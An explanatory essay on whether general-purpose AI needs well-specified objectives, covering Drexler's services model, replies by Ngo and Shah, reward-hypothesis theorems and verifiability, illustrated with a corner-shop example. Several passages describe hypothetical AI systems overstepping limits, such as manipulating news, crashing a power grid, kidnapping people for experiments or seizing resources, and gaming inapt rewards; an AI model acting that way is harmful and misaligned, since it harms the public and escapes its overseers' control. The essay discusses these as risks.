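# Whether general-purpose AI systems need well-specified objectives and reward functions to be useful

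## The dispute and the ideas it depends on

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can apply to many kinds of work, including work its developers didn't plan for. Researchers disagree about how precisely people must specify what such a system should achieve before it becomes useful. One side holds that it needs a well-specified objective, because a system without a clear test of success produces nothing of value and a system with the wrong test does harm. The other holds that a broad objective, such as making a simulated company profitable, can be enough to produce a system that plans well, and that nobody then has to define each task in advance. Much of the dispute goes back to January 2019, when Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence* and two younger researchers answered him.

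Suppose the owner of a corner shop hands its management to an AI system. The system can read the sales records, order from suppliers, set prices, answer customers' messages and pay bills from an account that starts with $5,000. A part-time employee stocks the shelves. The owner's only instruction is "run the shop well", and she will review the results after a year.

That instruction leaves a lot open. "Well" might mean profit this year or loyal customers in three years. The owner has not said whether the system may drop newspapers that sell badly but bring in pensioners, or sign a two-year lease on a freezer. A human manager would ask about some of this and make a decent guess at the rest. Whether an AI system could do the same depends partly on how its developers trained it.

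### How developers train a model

Most general-purpose systems today are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers in stages, each with its own objective.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text. A text is a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, where a token is a word or a piece of one. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible, averaged over a huge collection of writing:

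Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "the shop closes at six" and, after the first four words, the model gives "six" a probability of 0.2. The natural logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.6. If a change in the parameters raises the probability to 0.5, the logarithm rises to about −0.7, and training keeps changes of that kind. Nobody labels the text by hand. The model learns grammar and a good deal about invoices, suppliers and opening hours because this helps it predict the next token.

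After pretraining alone, a model is awkward to use. It may follow a request with another request, because text on the internet often does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later-stage training, describes this condition as "knowledge without behavior". Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning. They collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model on the same kind of sum, counting only the response tokens.

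In reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most for the dispute, the model makes its own attempts, a rule called the reward function gives each attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) writes this function as R(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y, and it can encode a task-specific measure, people's preferences, breaches of a constraint or the result of an automatic check.

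To base the reward on people's preferences, developers usually collect human judgements of a model's responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the first model's attempts. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *What Broke & Why*, its weak point is that another model can fool the reward model.

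Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without the reward model. For a mathematics problem the program compares the result with the known solution, and for a coding problem it runs a set of tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as an improvement on RLHF because it needs no human feedback. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

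r(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

Here r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The second term measures how far the model's behaviour has drifted from a reference model, typically an earlier version of itself, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised.

One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model try the same problem several times and compares the rewards. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, and four of sixteen attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt is then 0.75 above the mean and each failing one 0.25 below it. Training adjusts the parameters to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely (the full method also rescales these differences). The model gets no explanation of why the four attempts passed. If all sixteen get the same score, the comparison gives it nothing to learn from.

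The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the language model Mellum 2 was trained with program-checked rewards because every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous check, and because the noise of a learned reward model could have swamped the training signal. In a shop, a program can read the bank balance to the cent, but it has no such check for the other things the owner cares about.

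### Three places where an objective enters

In this debate, "objective" can mean what developers train a system to achieve, what a user tells it to achieve, or the success criterion, which is the test a person or program uses to judge whether it succeeded. Each of these can be exact or vague independently of the others.

| Where the objective enters | An exact version for the shop | A vague version for the shop |
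| --- | --- | --- |
| Training signal | The final bank balance in a simulated shop | Ratings from people who disagree about good management |
| Instruction in use | "Reorder milk when fewer than 20 cartons remain" | "Run the shop well" |
| Success criterion | The account holds at least $8,000 after a year | The owner feels that the shop is in good hands |

A developer might train a model on mathematics and code, where every reward is 0 or 1. The shop owner tells the model to run the shop well, and after a year she judges it by the balance. The objective was exact in training, vague in the instruction and exact in the judging. Another owner could take a model whose manner was shaped by thousands of conflicting human ratings and give it only the order about milk, which anyone can check by counting cartons.

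Exactness in training can also be misleading. The pretraining loss is calculated exactly, but nothing in its formula is about keeping a shop. A reward model returns a precise number, such as 3.7, to represent judgements that people made but could not have written down as a rule.

The training signal also differs from the instruction in that it shapes a system's behaviour only during training. Drexler stresses that learning and competent performance are separable. A shop system with fixed parameters gets no reward when it sells a carton of milk. It follows the owner's instruction using the habits and skills it learned in training. A claim that a system "has a vague objective" is unclear unless the speaker says which of the three objectives is vague.

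### Drexler's services model

Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI imagined a single agent that learns, plans and acts across every field in pursuit of some goal of its own. Drexler thought this picture owed too much to human minds. He proposed looking at how people develop AI systems in practice. A development team picks a task, then trains, tests and releases a system for it. The product is a service that performs a task for a client with bounded time and resources.

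His favourite example is translation, which he uses to argue that a system can have broad knowledge without having a broad goal. A translation system might have superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human psychology, since all of it helps with translating books on those subjects, but its task would still end when it had translated the text.

The collection of services as a whole is general because one of them builds new services when a client needs something that no existing service offers. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. His slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico (Drexler 2019) contrast it with the single agent on several points. The agent evaluates its actions with a global utility function, a single scale of value for every outcome in the world, while a service evaluates its actions with the objective function of its task.

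In the corner shop, one service would forecast demand, another would draft orders, and others would handle prices, messages and accounts. Some of these services could be agents, since Drexler did not object to agents that pursue bounded tasks. For decisions with large effects, he wanted the system to offer options and a person to choose, so the owner would still decide about the newspapers and the freezer.

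His case against the alternative depends on the difficulty of defining a reward function for it. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, a questioner asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than one with only one of the two. Drexler answered that he did not find it coherent to train one system on everything in the world with some objective function. He imagined a learner that had to acquire organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked: "What's the reward function, and why do we think of that as one task?" Drexler's report describes the same doubt as an engineering problem. Someone would have to choose inputs, outputs and objective functions that trained the system efficiently on all of these tasks, at a time when researchers struggled to transfer learning even between similar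 games.

However, he did not ask for a written definition of every task. He pointed out that no one developing a translation system formally specifies what it means to translate. The training data, objective functions and resource limits define the task implicitly. He did not oppose open-ended training either. He accepted that human-like tasks are often ill-defined and call for exploration and creative planning, and that training on them could build skills that people then apply to bounded tasks.

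The combination of an open-ended goal and open-ended access alarmed him. One of his examples is a reinforcement learning system with full internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet that a price will fall and then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

### The replies by Ngo and Shah

Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, responded to the report in January 2019. Shah's summary appeared on 8 January, according to the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* entry. Ngo (2019) published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January, but wrote it before reading Shah's summary.

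Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that separate services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. But he expected the first strongly superhuman system to be an agent with open-ended goals. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they acquired it by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. Many machine-learning researchers, he wrote, expected to reach superhuman AI in a similar way, by training agents with reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Even if people later used those agents as services, the agents would still lack the bounds that Drexler's model predicts.

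He also doubted that complex work divides neatly between services. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He also argued that efficiency would push companies to hand over decisions. Once one AI system gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, and somebody may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

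Ngo's two scenarios concern different objectives. One involves training a system in a simulated world. In the other, which Ngo offers as a warning, a company instructs a finished system to "maximise shareholder value". The proposal to train a system on the profits of a simulated company combines the simulated setting with the goal from the other scenario, and it goes further than anything Ngo recommended.

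Shah was closer to Drexler on long-term planning. In the discussion under his summary, he said that the techniques of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to use them to get planning over very long periods. The one concrete route he knew of that seemed somewhat plausible was to run powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment, which might find an agent that plans far ahead because only such agents do well there. In a simulated shop, for example, profitable moves such as opening a second branch or building a reputation for fairness might cost money for years before they bring any in. Shah thought that Drexler had not engaged enough with this possibility.

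The two also disagreed about integration. Shah expected services to come first, and then a single, closely integrated system to overtake them task by task as computing power, data and model size grew. Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining well-focused components, because a general system has to perform many tasks that serve different ends.

### The two arguments

The argument for well-specified objectives, put somewhat more bluntly than Drexler puts it, is that people need a way to tell good results from bad ones to train a system or rely on it. Nobody can specify such a test for a system that is supposed to do everything, and a vague test is not enough to pick out useful behaviour, either in training or in use. If someone substitutes an exact measure, such as the money in an account, a capable system will pursue it by means that nobody wanted. Useful and safe systems are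 therefore those with bounded tasks and clear tests.

The argument for broad objectives is that a simple reward in a complex environment can teach a system general skills. A simulated company, for example, can contain more tasks than anyone could list, while the reward for running it, profit, takes one line to write. A system that earns a high reward there must have learned to forecast, negotiate and plan, although nobody defined those tasks. It would then have a general planning capacity, which is the ability to form and carry out multi-step plans for goals that did not occur in training. People can use that capacity for whatever they need done.

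### What changed after 2019

Neither side built its case around a model that first learns from text. As late as 2021, AI100, a Stanford study of the field, described most recent successful systems as relying at least partly on examples labelled by people, and reinforcement learning from reward signals as the other productive framework. Drexler and Ngo both came close to the idea. Drexler noted that translation systems gained knowledge of indefinite scope from large bodies of text, and Ngo imagined a system that learned from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do. But Drexler expected many differentiated systems, and the agents that Ngo and Shah had in mind would become general by acting in a world.

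Today's general models get most of their breadth from pretraining, before they have taken any actions. The same parameters then handle translation, programming and conversation, which Drexler had expected to assign to substantially distinct systems. Reinforcement learning comes late and works on abilities that largely exist already. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source". A pretrained model can write a passable plan for a corner shop without ever having been rewarded for selling anything, so an agent that learns to plan from scratch in a simulated world is no longer the obvious starting point for the second argument.

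Drexler's question about the reward function now has a practical answer that he did not consider. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA ran a single stage of reinforcement learning across all the environments it had, including office work, software engineering, web search, mathematics, safety and chat. Each kind of task had its own way of scoring an attempt, and NVIDIA did not look for one reward to cover them all. The shop owner who uses such a model gets a system trained on many separately scored tasks, none of which had to involve a shop.

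## What it means for an objective to be well specified

The owner of the corner shop has to decide what counts as running it well, whichever model she uses. She can get this wrong in several ways, and fixing one mistake can cause another.

### Vague, incomplete and inapt criteria

A success criterion is vague if a careful person applying it can't decide many cases. "Run the shop well" is an example. Suppose the system raises profit by a third but loses half of the pensioners who came in for newspapers. Even after long thought, the owner may not know whether this is what she asked for. She can decide extreme cases, such as bankruptcy, but most realistic outcomes lie in between.

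"The bank balance after one year" is unambiguous, because anyone can read the number and compare it with another. But it is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out things its author cares about, such as the pensioners, the part-time employee's hours and the supplier's invoice that falls due in week 53.

"The number of sales" is just as precise, but it is inapt because it rewards the wrong thing. A system could score very well by selling milk at a cent a carton or making each customer pay for every item separately. One way to tell an inapt criterion from an incomplete one is to hold everything else fixed. If two years were otherwise alike, the owner would prefer the one that left more money in the bank, but she would have no reason to prefer the one with more till receipts. The distinction is a matter of degree, since more sales usually do bring more profit in an ordinary shop. A badly incomplete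 criterion can also do as much harm as an inapt one when a capable system pursues it.

| Criterion for the shop | Can people apply it? | Does it reward what the owner wants? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Run the shop well" | Only in extreme cases | Yes, as far as it goes |
| "Make the shop look busy" | Only in extreme cases | No |
| Number of sales | Always | No |
| Bank balance after one year | Always | In part |
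| At least 20 cartons of milk in the fridge at opening time | Always | Yes, for this one job |

A well-specified objective must be precise enough for people to apply, and it must reward what they want. An objective can meet either condition without the other. If a shop owner replaces "run the shop well" with "number of sales", the objective becomes precise but no longer rewards what the owner wants.

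A criterion can meet both conditions and still be hard to learn from, because the result comes late. If the shop system makes 20 decisions a day, the year-end balance is a single number for 7,300 decisions. If two simulated years end at $8,200 and $7,900, the system can't tell from the balances alone which orders or prices caused the $300 difference. This problem, known as delayed reward, would remain even if the owner cared only about the balance.

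Developers often add rewards for intermediate progress to help a system learn a task, but these rewards can also change the task slightly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, describes agents that search for information before answering a question. An agent earns between 0 and 1 for how well its final answer matches the correct one, plus up to 0.25 for progress in retrieving useful material. The bonus gives the model something to learn from even when several attempts at a question receive the same answer score. A perfect answer still always outranks a worthless one, but the bonus can reverse the order of two answers with similar scores, so the researchers tested different bonus sizes on 3,840 recorded attempts before choosing one.

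### Translation without a definition

A formal specification of success is a statement in mathematics, logic or code that determines whether any given result counts as a success. Developers can also leave the criterion unwritten and let examples and human judgements imply it, as in Drexler's translation system.

The Google translation system that Drexler describes learned from tens of millions of pairs of sentences, each with the same meaning in two languages. Each pair reflects one person's decision about how to translate a sentence. The training formula is exact, but it only pushes the system's output towards what people wrote, and everything the system learns about tone or idiom comes from the pairs. The criterion for a good translation is imprecise in some cases, and good translators can disagree about a line of poetry. But the task is sharply focused, because it ends once the system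 has translated the sentence it was given. Drexler adds that this stays true however much intelligence someone applies to the sentence.

Drexler extends the point to medicine. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, had described a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments because nothing in its goal ruled this out. Drexler answers that medical research consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling biological systems and managing projects. Human oversight is one of those jobs, and the law often requires it. He argues that a developer could automate these jobs one after another without defining human welfare.

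He thinks that this way of specifying tasks "may generalize quite widely", though he also calls the range of suitable tasks an open question. That caution seems right. Translation has a huge number of finished examples, each short enough to judge quickly. Running a corner shop is different, because nobody has tens of millions of records of shops run well, and a year of shopkeeping takes far longer to judge than a sentence.

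Drexler opposes goals without limits. An ordinary development project, as he describes it, has limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. The task "Tidy up the supplier list by Friday and spend nothing" has limits like these, even though nobody can define tidiness. "Maximise the company's profit" is far more precise, since accountants can calculate profit to the cent, but no amount of profit completes the task. Drexler expects enormous risks from autonomous corporations that pursue profit without constraint.

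A goal can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly remarked that a system told to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns a single game and can be stated exactly, but it sets no limit on time or materials.

Drexler himself says that useful systems can do without formal definitions, so showing that they can does not refute him. But he does see a limit to informal methods. He writes that criteria for what people approve of may be fairly straightforward for a self-driving car and intractable for tasks that could have broad effects on human affairs. On his account, then, informal methods are enough for a task largely because its bounds exclude most of the difficult cases.

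### The reward hypothesis

Drexler's doubt about finding a reward function for a universal learner leads to a more general problem, which is whether every goal has a reward function at all. Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume that it does. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated the assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives over time. In the most common version, the quantity to maximise is

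V = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E stands for the average over chance outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) uses a more general form in which γ may differ from one event to the next, so the same formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

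Suppose the shop system's reward is each day's profit. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, $100 earned a year from now counts as about $2.55 today, so the system has almost no reason to build a reputation. With γ at 0.999, the same $100 counts as about $69. The owner never mentioned a discount factor, but whoever writes the reward function has to pick one, and that choice settles much of the tradeoff she left open between profit now and loyal customers later.

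*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as central to current reinforcement learning theory and its applications. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it as one of three assumptions that have shaped the whole field. If it were true without exception, every objective in the dispute would have an exact version, even if people described it vaguely.

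### Tasks that no simple reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. She may instead rank policies, or rank step-by-step records of what Bob did, and she can leave some of them unranked. Her rewards must be Markov, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, meaning they depend on the current situation and action (and perhaps the next situation) but not on earlier history. Rewards that depend on the whole history are much harder to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

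The researchers proved that some tasks have no Markov reward under each of these ways of describing a task. Their smallest interesting example has two situations and two actions, and Bob must choose each action in exactly one situation. In the shop, the situations could be morning and evening, and the actions could be discounting bread and discounting milk. The owner wants both discounts every day, in either order.

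Let a and b be the rewards for discounting bread and milk in the morning, and c and d the rewards for discounting bread and milk in the evening. The routines she accepts earn a + d (bread, then milk) and b + c (milk, then bread). The routines she rejects earn a + c (bread twice) and b + d (milk twice). Each pair of totals adds up to a + b + c + d, so no rewards she picks can make both accepted routines score higher than both rejected ones. Giving the evening's rewards less weight doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

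The same thing happens when a robot on a grid has to keep moving in one direction, and any direction will do. In both cases the value of an action depends on what the system does in other states, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

The shop owner can easily fix this by including the morning's discount in the description of the evening and giving a reward of 1 when the evening discount differs from it. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group resolved the two-action example in a similar way, by constructing a richer state. So the result limits what a reward can express for a given description of the world, but a designer who can add memory to that description can often avoid the limit.

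Abel and colleagues also measured how often tasks can't be expressed by a reward function. In small artificial environments, most with four situations and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and tested whether a suitable reward function existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures aren't confined to contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done.

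The same paper also presents an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment Alice can describe completely, either finds a reward that captures her task or correctly reports that none exists. The researchers tested it on a standard problem, a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the robot sometimes slips sideways. The usual reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire, is exact and looks sensible, but it was incomplete for Alice's purpose. She accepted only policies that were extremely cautious near the fire, and a robot trained on the usual reward learned slightly different habits. With the algorithm's reward, the robot learned one of the acceptable policies.

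One theorem in the paper is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will enter before she can write his reward. The developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know the environment in advance, because the system is meant for any shop, office or laboratory.

### When a reward exists

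Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples, but no general rule for which tasks a reward can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three ways of ranking policies. Bowling and colleagues instead start from the goal, which they treat as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. They prove that a Markov reward and a discount factor exist for the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

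| Condition | What it requires | An owner who breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two prospects, she prefers one or finds them equally good | She has no view on whether extra profit makes up for losing the pensioners |
| Transitivity | Her preferences don't run in a circle | She prefers bread offers to milk offers, milk to fruit, and fruit to bread |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves her preference between them unchanged | She wants the highest profit for which average waste stays under a cap |
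| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | She would accept no sum of money for any added risk of selling spoiled food |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures only scales her preference between them, by a factor from 0 to 1 | She wants the evening's discount to differ from the morning's |

The first four conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, u. The fifth lets a designer split that utility into rewards for single steps:

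u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The value of a history that begins with event t and continues as h is the reward for t plus the discounted value of h. The two-discount task doesn't fit this formula, because the owner prefers an evening discount on milk if bread was discounted in the morning, and on bread if milk was. Under the formula, the morning event can't reverse her preference between the evening options, since it adds the same reward to both and multiplies their values by the same discount factor.

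Without the fifth condition, one can still define a reward in a loose sense, as the change in utility that each new event brings, given everything before it. But Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating this may require a complete memory of the history, which a system or observer with limited capacity may not have.

For vague criteria, the condition that matters most is completeness, which requires that the owner can compare any two outcomes. An owner who is indifferent between two outcomes satisfies it, but one who can't say how they compare does not. A reward function can't represent that inability to compare, because it gives every outcome a number and any two numbers have an order. A system trained on such a function will therefore treat the pensioners' loss as better than, worse than or equal to some amount of profit, even if the owner never decided the matter. Training is still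 possible. When Alice leaves some policies unranked, Abel and colleagues require only that the reward match the rankings she did give. A suitable reward may then exist, but it will also rank the policies she left unranked, in ways nobody chose on purpose.

A group's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's are transitive. Suppose the shop has three owners. The first prefers bread offers to milk and milk to fruit, the second prefers milk to fruit and fruit to bread, and the third prefers fruit to bread and bread to milk. Bread then beats milk, milk beats fruit, and fruit beats bread, each by two votes to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) works through a cycle with the same proportions. Each majority requires a positive difference in reward, but the differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so no reward fits all three comparisons.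 This is a problem for developers who learn a reward from many people's pooled judgements.

### Several aims and one number

The owner wants profit, happy customers and little waste, and it seems crude to combine these into one number. David Silver and three co-authors, including Sutton, wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Replying in *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that it can, but object that fixed weights cannot pick out some reasonable compromises.

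Three plans for the shop are each scored from 0 to 10 on profit and on service. One scores 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a balanced plan scores 4 and 4. An owner might well choose the balanced plan. But no weights on profit and service that add up to 1 would make it win, because it always totals 4 while one of the other plans totals at least 5.

This is an objection to adding up weighted scores, but there are other ways to get a single number. The owner could rank each plan by the lower of its two scores, and the balanced plan would win with 4, against 0 for each of the others. That rule depends on the year's running totals, so the state would need more memory, as it did for the two discounts. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is critical of the reward hypothesis but concedes that having several aims does not refute it, because a fixed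 formula can combine them and the state can account for weights that change with circumstances.

Fixed requirements are harder to express as a single reward. Suppose the owner wants as much expected profit as possible, provided that the shop throws away no more than 100 kilograms of food a month on average. Plan A earns $2,000 and wastes 100 kilograms. Plan B earns $10,000 but wastes 150, which exceeds the cap, so she prefers A. Plan C earns $4,000 and wastes 50. A coin toss between A and C has an expected profit of $3,000 and expected waste of 75 kilograms. A coin toss between B and C has an expected profit of $7,000 and expected waste of 100 kilograms, which is within the cap, so she prefers it. Mixing the same plan C into both options has reversed her preference between A and B. This violates the independence condition, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example, so no single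 reward maximised on average can represent her goal.

Strict priorities are also a problem, because an owner who puts food safety before any amount of profit breaks the continuity condition. Vamplew and colleagues cite such orderings as ones that a single number can't represent. Perhaps few people hold such priorities. An owner who would accept no added risk of spoiled food for any sum would have to stop selling fresh food, and most shopkeepers continue to sell it.

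Their more practical argument is that a system trained on separate scores for profit, service and waste can adjust quickly when the owner's priorities shift, whereas a system trained only on the combined number has no record of what went into that number. For a similar reason, Drexler prefers systems that offer options and leave the choice to a person. He doubts that people's preferences always reduce to a consistent utility function.

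### From existence to a written reward

Even where all five conditions hold, the theorem of Bowling and colleagues only establishes that a reward exists. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing it, but it takes the person's preferences as input. Suppose the owner cares about just ten yes-or-no features of a year, such as whether the pensioners stayed and whether the employee got her holiday. That makes 1,024 possible years. To place them all on one scale, someone could fix the best and worst years as endpoints and, for each of the other 1,022, ask the owner what odds of getting the best year rather than the worst would be exactly as good. Few people could answer a dozen such questions consistently, and a real year has far more than ten features. The proof assumes that someone can express the goal rationally. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the psychological evidence that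 people depart from the axioms, but reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour people show in pursuing it.

Abel and colleagues write that reward is "notoriously hard to specify". They quote earlier work by their co-author Michael Littman and others, who called it challenging to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". A designer can also see things that the learner can't, and Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by letting the reward depend on the designer's observations. In the shop, the owner would then have to hear the customers' complaints herself and turn them into numbers throughout the year.

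The existence of a reward also doesn't mean that a system can learn from it. Abel and colleagues studied only what a reward can express, so a single figure at the end of the year counts as an acceptable reward in their analysis. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a review of this work, notes that expressive power is only one criterion for judging a way of stating goals, and that researchers have historically valued rewards more for the computation they make possible.

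The negative theorems are also limited, because they concern only rewards that match a person's preferences exactly. A shop system could be very useful even if it ranked a few hundred middling years in an order its owner would dispute. The people who wrote Google's sentence pairs decided how much clumsiness to accept for the sake of accuracy each time they translated a sentence. The system learned this trade-off from their translations, so they never had to state it.

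## Whether vague success criteria make a general system useless

The argument that vague success criteria make a general system useless has three premises. It starts from the observation that managers and designers leave behind nothing comparable to the sentence pairs from which Google's system learned to translate.

1. To train a system, or to choose the best of its outputs, someone needs a signal that ranks results from worse to better.
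2. A vague criterion ranks results poorly, because it leaves most realistic cases undecided.
3. The most valuable general work, such as managing a business or choosing a research question, has vague criteria.

If the premises hold, general systems will do the most valuable work badly.

Suppose the shop system drafts two plans for December. One keeps the shop open until nine, and the other sells gift hampers at a thin margin. The owner reads both and says they seem fine. If she says this about every pair of plans, her verdicts contain no preferences that could be used to train the system.

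Learning does seem to need some ranking of results, but that ranking can come from other work. A system might learn to compare costs and foresee trouble by practicing on tasks with clear results, then apply those skills to the December plans. So the argument also requires that little carries over from checkable tasks to vague ones. It also needs a reason to think that a system that does vague tasks badly is useless, since people often pay for mediocre work.

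Richard Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, points out in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (2026) that "make the company more profitable" could refer to this quarter's earnings or to value over many years. He concludes that AI won't do such work well for people who can't agree on the reward. One of his own examples suggests that this is too strong. His team had earlier built a simulated economy and trained an AI planner to set taxes in it, with equality multiplied by productivity as the objective. Few people would accept that as the definition of a good economy, and Socher notes that it ignores the environment, but the team could still use it to search for taxes with a better tradeoff between equality and productivity.

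### The checkability thesis

In 2025 the AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy proposed that AI automates work to the extent that someone can check the results. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

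Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, each solution takes seconds to check, many can be checked at once, the results closely match the solutions' real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

Vagueness affects only some of these conditions. A real shop's balance after one year is a clear criterion, but it takes a year to check, and the owner has only one shop to check it in. By contrast, she may have no idea how to define a good sign for the shop window and still be able to sort fifty signs by quality in a morning. Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. The vagueness of valuable work therefore depends partly on how much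 effort people have put into judging it.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check and that AI has now solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore contain few hard-to-check tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether AI does worse on such tasks.

In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn to do. His argument is that a system can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes his summary that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while AI easily automates what they can verify. This is relevant to Drexler's question about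 the reward function for a universal learner, because a person can often recognise good work without being able to specify it.

In the fuller text of his post, which MarketNews reproduces, Karpathy says that AI can still progress on tasks nobody can verify, but only through imitation or skills that happen to generalise, and that creative and strategic work lags as a result. Willison also quotes a later post in which Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's voice mode, which stumbles over simple questions, with OpenAI's coding system, which can spend an hour restructuring a program. Karpathy credits explicit, checkable rewards for much of the progress in coding. The comparison is imperfect because, as Willison notes, the voice mode runs on a much older model.

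Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had drawn a different conclusion from a similar premise. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, he worried that AI would serve measurable goals better than vague ones. A company could use it to get more clicks or profit, but it would help less with giving visitors real value or acting responsibly. Bad tendencies in society would then gain power, while ordinary people would gain much less. This worry is about who benefits from general systems, and it assumes they are very useful to somebody, so it hardly supports the claim that they are useless.

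### What a noisy judge costs

A judge applying a vague criterion may give inconsistent verdicts or be biased in the same direction every time. These two faults affect learning very differently.

Take two outputs, one of which really is better, and a judge who picks the better one with probability p. Collect n independent verdicts and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

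P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

An n of ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²), where ln 20 is about 3, is enough to keep that chance below 5%. By this formula, a judge who is right 90% of the time needs 10 comparisons, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 600. The ratio is 64 before rounding, because the weaker judge's margin over a coin toss is eight times smaller (5 points against 40) and the formula squares it. The inequality overestimates the number needed, which an exact calculation puts at 3 and roughly 270, but both methods show a steep rise as accuracy falls. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information, so adding more of them doesn't help.

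Professional judges seem to do much better than 55%. In *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in 44 occupations compare pieces of work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume their errors were independent, each expert was right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71. By the formula above, 15 comparisons would then be enough to rank two reports reliably. But each comparison took an expert more than an hour, so the ranking would take about two working days. Training can spread its comparisons over many pairs and doesn't need a firm verdict on each, but it still requires paid expert time.

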